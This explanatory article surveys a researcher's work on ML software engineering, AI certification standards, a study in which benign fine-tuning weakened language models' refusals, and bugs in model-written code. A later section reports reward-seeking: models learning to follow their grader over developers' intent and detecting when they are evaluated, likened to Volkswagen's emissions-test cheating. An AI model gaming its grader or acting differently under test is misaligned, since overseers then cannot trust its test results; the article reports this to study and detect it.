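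PRISM calculated the chance of reaching the goal, so an agent that hides in a corner and never collides scores zero. The 10% figure is hard to reconcile with the training results. A perfect episode earns 91 points and a failed one loses at least 100, yet the agent with the distance reward averaged about 23 points. Unless that total includes the extra reward, the agent must have reached the goal in well over half of its training episodes. The model that PRISM analysed recorded the agent's cell but not the adversary's, which may be why it behaved differently from the agent. A proof about a model applies to the real system only as far as the model is accurate, and this model covered a grid of only 36 cells.

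### The standards since 2021

ISO/IEC TR 5469, on AI and functional safety, was still in preparation when Tambon and colleagues wrote their review, and came out in 2024. It describes risks and methods for systems that use AI in safety functions but, as a technical report, imposes no requirements. ISO/PAS 8800, for road vehicles, followed in December 2024. It extends ISO 26262 and a companion standard on hazards that arise without a malfunction. It requires developers to derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage the data accordingly, and argue, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable, but leaves much of the choice of methods and thresholds to them. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO issues before a full international standard is ready.

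The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance since 2021. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system performs its intended function safely within a declared range of conditions. Applicants should show how they selected and labelled their data, how they tested the model for robustness, and how they will notice if its performance declines in service. EASA also holds that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and the learning process that produced it. Tambon and colleagues similarly argued that a specification must cover all three.

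The guidance is not yet binding. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them under supervision, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to adapt the general framework to each area of aviation.

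The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is writing the technical standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. The August 2025 draft treats the models and the processing of their data as a single unit, with its own requirements for data and performance. The committee regards a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. This is close to Nikanjam's view that a learned system is still software, except that the committee calls a model correct if it meets an agreed threshold for errors.

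The draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also excludes the two most critical of aviation's five assurance levels, those for functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The committee left reinforcement learning for a second edition. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee hoped at the time to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the document as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026.

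The 2021 conclusion is therefore out of date for cars, where developers and assessors now have a published, though provisional, specification to work from. It still largely holds in aviation. The authorities have mostly decided what to ask for, and a standard for the less critical functions is close, but there is not yet even a draft standard for learned components whose failure could bring down an aircraft.

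## Language models and the wider field of AI safety

The draft aviation standard covers only models that stop learning before they enter service, but companies often train released language models further for their own purposes. Nikanjam's most direct work on alignment, the degree to which a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend, is a study of whether harmless further training can make a model less safe. He wrote it with Taraghi, Pequignot, Merzouk and Khomh. It came out in November 2025, and they later revised it.

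### Harmless training, weaker refusals

Taraghi and colleagues compared four methods of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, in which developers train a small set of added parameters and leave the original weights fixed.

LoRA and IA³ are adapter-based methods, which adjust the network's internal calculations. LoRA corrects a weight matrix *W* by adding *BA*, the product of two thin matrices, scaled by a constant. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights, but at the study's main setting *B* and *A* together hold only 32,768. IA³ learns numbers that strengthen or weaken signals inside the network. Prompt-tuning and P-tuning are prompt-based methods. They learn "virtual tokens", lists of numbers that the model receives like extra words alongside the user's text.

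The team applied these methods to versions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using about 20,800 examples from one of two collections of ordinary conversations. They trained 264 variants and dropped 29 that produced invalid output or could no longer hold a sensible conversation, which left 235. They also trained 96 variants on coding exercises.

To measure safety, they gave each variant 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of eleven categories such as malware, fraud and adult content. Another model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each answer was safe. Before any tuning, Llama answered 94% of the requests safely, Gemma 92%, Qwen 84% and Mistral 55%.

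The fairness test had 15,876 multiple-choice questions on nine dimensions, such as age, nationality and religion. In one, a boy and a girl stay behind after a maths class, and the question is who is bad at maths. The right answer is "unknown" unless the text contains a clue. Besides accuracy, the team calculated a bias score, 2*b*/*n* − 1, where *n* is the number of answers that pick a person and *b* is the number of those that fit the stereotype. If 60 of 100 fit, the score is 0.2. For questions without a clue, the team multiplied this score by the share of wrong answers.

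Safety fell by an average of 2.6 points across all variants, which was not statistically significant, but the results differed a great deal between methods. The table gives effect sizes for the change from the original model. Under the guidelines the team used, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Method | Safety | Fairness accuracy, no clue | Fairness accuracy, with clue |
|---|---|---|---|
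| LoRA | Gain, not significant (0.40) | Loss (0.62) | No significant change |
| IA³ | Gain (0.64) | No significant change | No significant change |
| Prompt-tuning | Loss (0.73) | Loss (0.63) | Loss (0.82) |
| P-tuning | Loss (0.72) | Loss (0.86) | Loss (0.58) |

Taraghi and colleagues conclude that adapter-based methods are generally safer and fairer. Their direct comparisons support this for safety. IA³ did better than both prompt-based methods, with effect sizes above 0.9, and LoRA did better than P-tuning, with an effect size of 0.79. The contrast is weaker for fairness because LoRA did about as much damage as prompt-tuning on questions without a clue, so the good result applies to IA³ and not to adapters in general.

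The result for P-tuning may also depend on the number of virtual tokens. In a follow-up with a single training setup, 20 tokens lowered safety by 15.3 points, but 50 tokens raised it by 2.3 and 100 by 2.6. In the same setup, IA³ raised it by only 1.0. These figures are hard to reconcile with the team's view that such settings change the size of the effects without reversing the broad pattern, but they are averages over only four models and could be noise. P-tuning lowered fairness accuracy at every length.

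The results also depended on the original model. Gemma was the only one with a significant average loss of safety (effect size 1.04), and it got worse in all eleven categories. Even after tuning, though, it gave fewer unsafe answers than Qwen in the setup the team examined most closely. Llama's safety hardly changed, but in a quarter of its configurations, accuracy on questions that contained no clue fell by 30 points or more. Qwen held up best on fairness, and Mistral's safety varied most across configurations.

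Safety fell most for child abuse and adult content, which had been among the safest categories. This is partly a ceiling effect, because three of the four original models had handled all 30 child abuse requests safely and could only get worse. Even so, an overall score can look steady while a model becomes less reliable on some of the most serious requests. Taraghi and colleagues advise developers to start from a well-aligned model, prefer adapters, and audit safety and fairness by category after tuning. The advice on auditing seems the best supported, but an audit would need more than 30 requests per category, because with only 30 a single answer moves the category's score by 3.3 points.

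Training on coding exercises also lowered safety (0.52), and about as much as comparable training on conversations. This extension used only one dataset.

The study's main limitation is that its models are far smaller than the leading ones and may react differently. The safety scores also come from automatic judges, and no people labelled the answers. GPT-4.1 rechecked 19,800 answers and agreed with Llama Guard 2 on 86% to 93% of them, depending on the method. The team acknowledges that it may have underestimated the worst damage by dropping the variants that failed.

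### Code from language models

Nikanjam's earlier work on language models was about the code they write. In *GitHub Copilot AI pair programmer*, Moradi Dakhel, Majdinasab and colleagues (2022) compared an early version of the coding assistant Copilot with students on five exercises from a Python course. The students' solutions were correct 59% of the time, compared with 35% to 52% for Copilot's, depending on how many of its suggestions were counted. Copilot's mistakes were, however, somewhat easier to repair.

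In *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024) sorted 333 pieces of faulty code from three models into ten bug patterns. Misinterpretation of the prompt was the most common, at 21%.

These figures describe systems that developers have long since replaced. Nikanjam's more recent work covers more than whether code is correct. *A Taxonomy of Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Python Code* (2025), which he co-wrote, describes 19 kinds of inefficiency, grouped under logic, performance, readability, maintainability and errors. In a survey, 58 practitioners and researchers largely confirmed the list. *ReCatcher* (2025), from the same group, applies regression testing to models that write code. Regression testing means repeating checks after a change to see whether anything that used to work has broken.

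Many programs now let a language model use tools and act by itself. In the independent study *When Agents Fail*, Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026) collected 1,268 bugs in such agents from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the forums of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Most of their eleven bug types would be familiar to any programmer, such as a wrong setting or a missing library. Others are specific to language models, such as parsing bugs, which occur when the model's answer is not in the format the program requires.

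Islam and colleagues also built an agent that labels bug reports for about one cent each. Their collection supports Nikanjam's premise that AI systems fail in many of the ways other software does. It is less informative about agents that run without visible errors but do the wrong thing, because developers mostly ask for help when something breaks.

### Three kinds of failure

Suppose a bank fine-tunes a language model to answer its customers' questions. If a fault in the training code cuts off the end of every example, the model learns to stop mid-sentence. If the bank asks for accurate and polite answers but doesn't specify that the model must refuse to help with fraud, the specification has a gap. Even if the code is correct and the specification includes that rule, the model's learned behaviour may depart from what the bank intended, for example by helping a fraudster who phrases a request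 in an unusual way.

Tambon and colleagues noted this last possibility in their certification review, writing that an algorithm may work as trained but not as intended. They also describe a scheme from the US Federal Aviation Administration that roughly matches the distinction. It requires that the stated behaviour is the desired behaviour (intent), that the system does what the statement requires (correctness), and that anything else in the system is harmless enough (acceptability). A gap in the specification violates intent, and a coding fault usually violates correctness. Unintended learned behaviour can violate either correctness or acceptability. The scheme is hard to enforce because it has no clear checklist, and few had adopted it at the time of the review.

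It is not always clear what counts as a bug in generated code. In the 2024 bug study, the model Codex had to write a function that checks whether a host is the local machine. Its code recognised "localhost" and two standard addresses, but the reference solution also accepted the computer's own network name, which the prompt never mentioned. The study counts this as a bug in the code, though it could equally be a gap in the prompt.

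Nikanjam's methods cover the three kinds of failure unevenly.

| Method | Faults in code | Gaps in the specification | Unintended learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuraLint and DRLinter | Find those their rules cover | No | No |
| Mutation testing | Checks whether tests would catch them | No | No |
| Quality profile | Only through poor measurements | No, the team must choose what to measure | Reveals a decline in whatever the team measures |
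| Certification review | Explains what existing standards cover | Extends the specification to data and learning | Surveys partial remedies |
| Formal analysis with PRISM | No | No, it needs a stated property | Yes, on a grid of 36 cells |
| Studies of model-written code | Classify them | Show some unclear prompts | Show misread prompts |
| Fine-tuning study | No | Suggests requirements developers may forget | Measures it on a fixed set of requests |

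His automatic tools mostly address faults in code. For unintended behaviour, his work mainly measures the problem or reviews what others have tried.

### Why AI safety needs engineering

Safety measures are software, so a fault can disable them. If the code that computes a model's rewards has a plus sign where there should be a minus, training will push the model towards the behaviour it was meant to discourage. If a filter for dangerous requests crashes and the program carries on without it, every request gets through. Neither failure requires a model with unusual goals, and ordinary code review or testing could catch both.

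Measurements of alignment also depend on sound data and code. Before using the fairness test, Taraghi and colleagues found problems in 232 of its questions. Some questions meant to detect gender bias compared two men. The team corrected 32 and removed the other 200. That is under 2% of the test, but such mistakes could matter much more in a smaller one.

Software engineering also helps with diagnosis. When a model behaves alarmingly, researchers have to check the software before they can tell whether the model learned something undesirable or the test was broken. This argument that engineering is necessary seems hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish how much danger remains once the software works properly.

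### When good test results mislead

Engineers use tests to infer how a system will behave in use. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a case where this inference fails. An agent in a game received a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run right instead of seeking the coin, so it would have passed any test with the coin in its usual place.

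A language model can similarly learn to aim for high marks from its grader, the system that scores its answers during training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves exactly like one that has learned the intended goal, so ordinary tests give both the same score.

To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and changed their beliefs about the grader. They did this by training each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded one thing and the users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to follow the grader. The run included no safety training, so the result may not carry over to released models. But it suggests that a training run like this one can strengthen an unintended goal even when the code works as designed and a tool like NeuraLint would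 find no faults.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reported more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. Suppose a model answers 330 harmful requests without a single unsafe answer. If real requests are like those in the test, one can be 95% confident that the true rate of unsafe answers is below about 0.9% (roughly 3/330). If the model can distinguish the test from real use, that calculation no longer applies to real use, and adding more requests of the same kind would not help.

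An engineer could answer that this problem has come up before. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and kept their pollution low only while a test was running, and researchers exposed this by measuring the exhaust on the road. The equivalent for language models is to monitor them after release, audit them again after every change, and use tests that look like real work. The experiment on o3 is good engineering because it tests for one specific way training could have gone wrong.

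Nikanjam has worked on keeping models reliable after release. *An Efficient Model Maintenance Approach for MLOps* (Majidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, proposed reusing earlier models, chosen by similarity, so that teams retrain less often. On five sets of time series data, this performed about as well as the best alternatives at an eighth of the computing time and cost. Forecasting is a favourable case, however, because the true value usually becomes known later, so the model's error can be measured. There is no such check when a chatbot gives harmful advice, so a person or another model has to read and judge the answers.

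Better specifications would also help. Based on the fine-tuning study, developers could require a tuned model to refuse harmful requests in each category at least as reliably as the original. But a specification describes behaviour, and a model that has learned only to win its grader's approval can meet it while someone is checking and still violate it at other times.

The engineering reply is therefore most convincing for failures that are frequent, visible and reversible, because a team can notice them and repair the system. It is much weaker for a failure that does irreparable damage the first time. Many people who worry about losing control of advanced AI have that kind of failure in mind.

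### Nikanjam's public position on wider risks

Neither Nikanjam's homepage nor the IVADO article contains a statement on loss of control, catastrophic risk from advanced AI, or AI regulation. In the article, "catastrophic" refers to the results of faults in machine learning software. No title on his own publication list, which ends in 2024, concerns these subjects. This absence is not evidence that he dismisses such risks or that he shares the concern.
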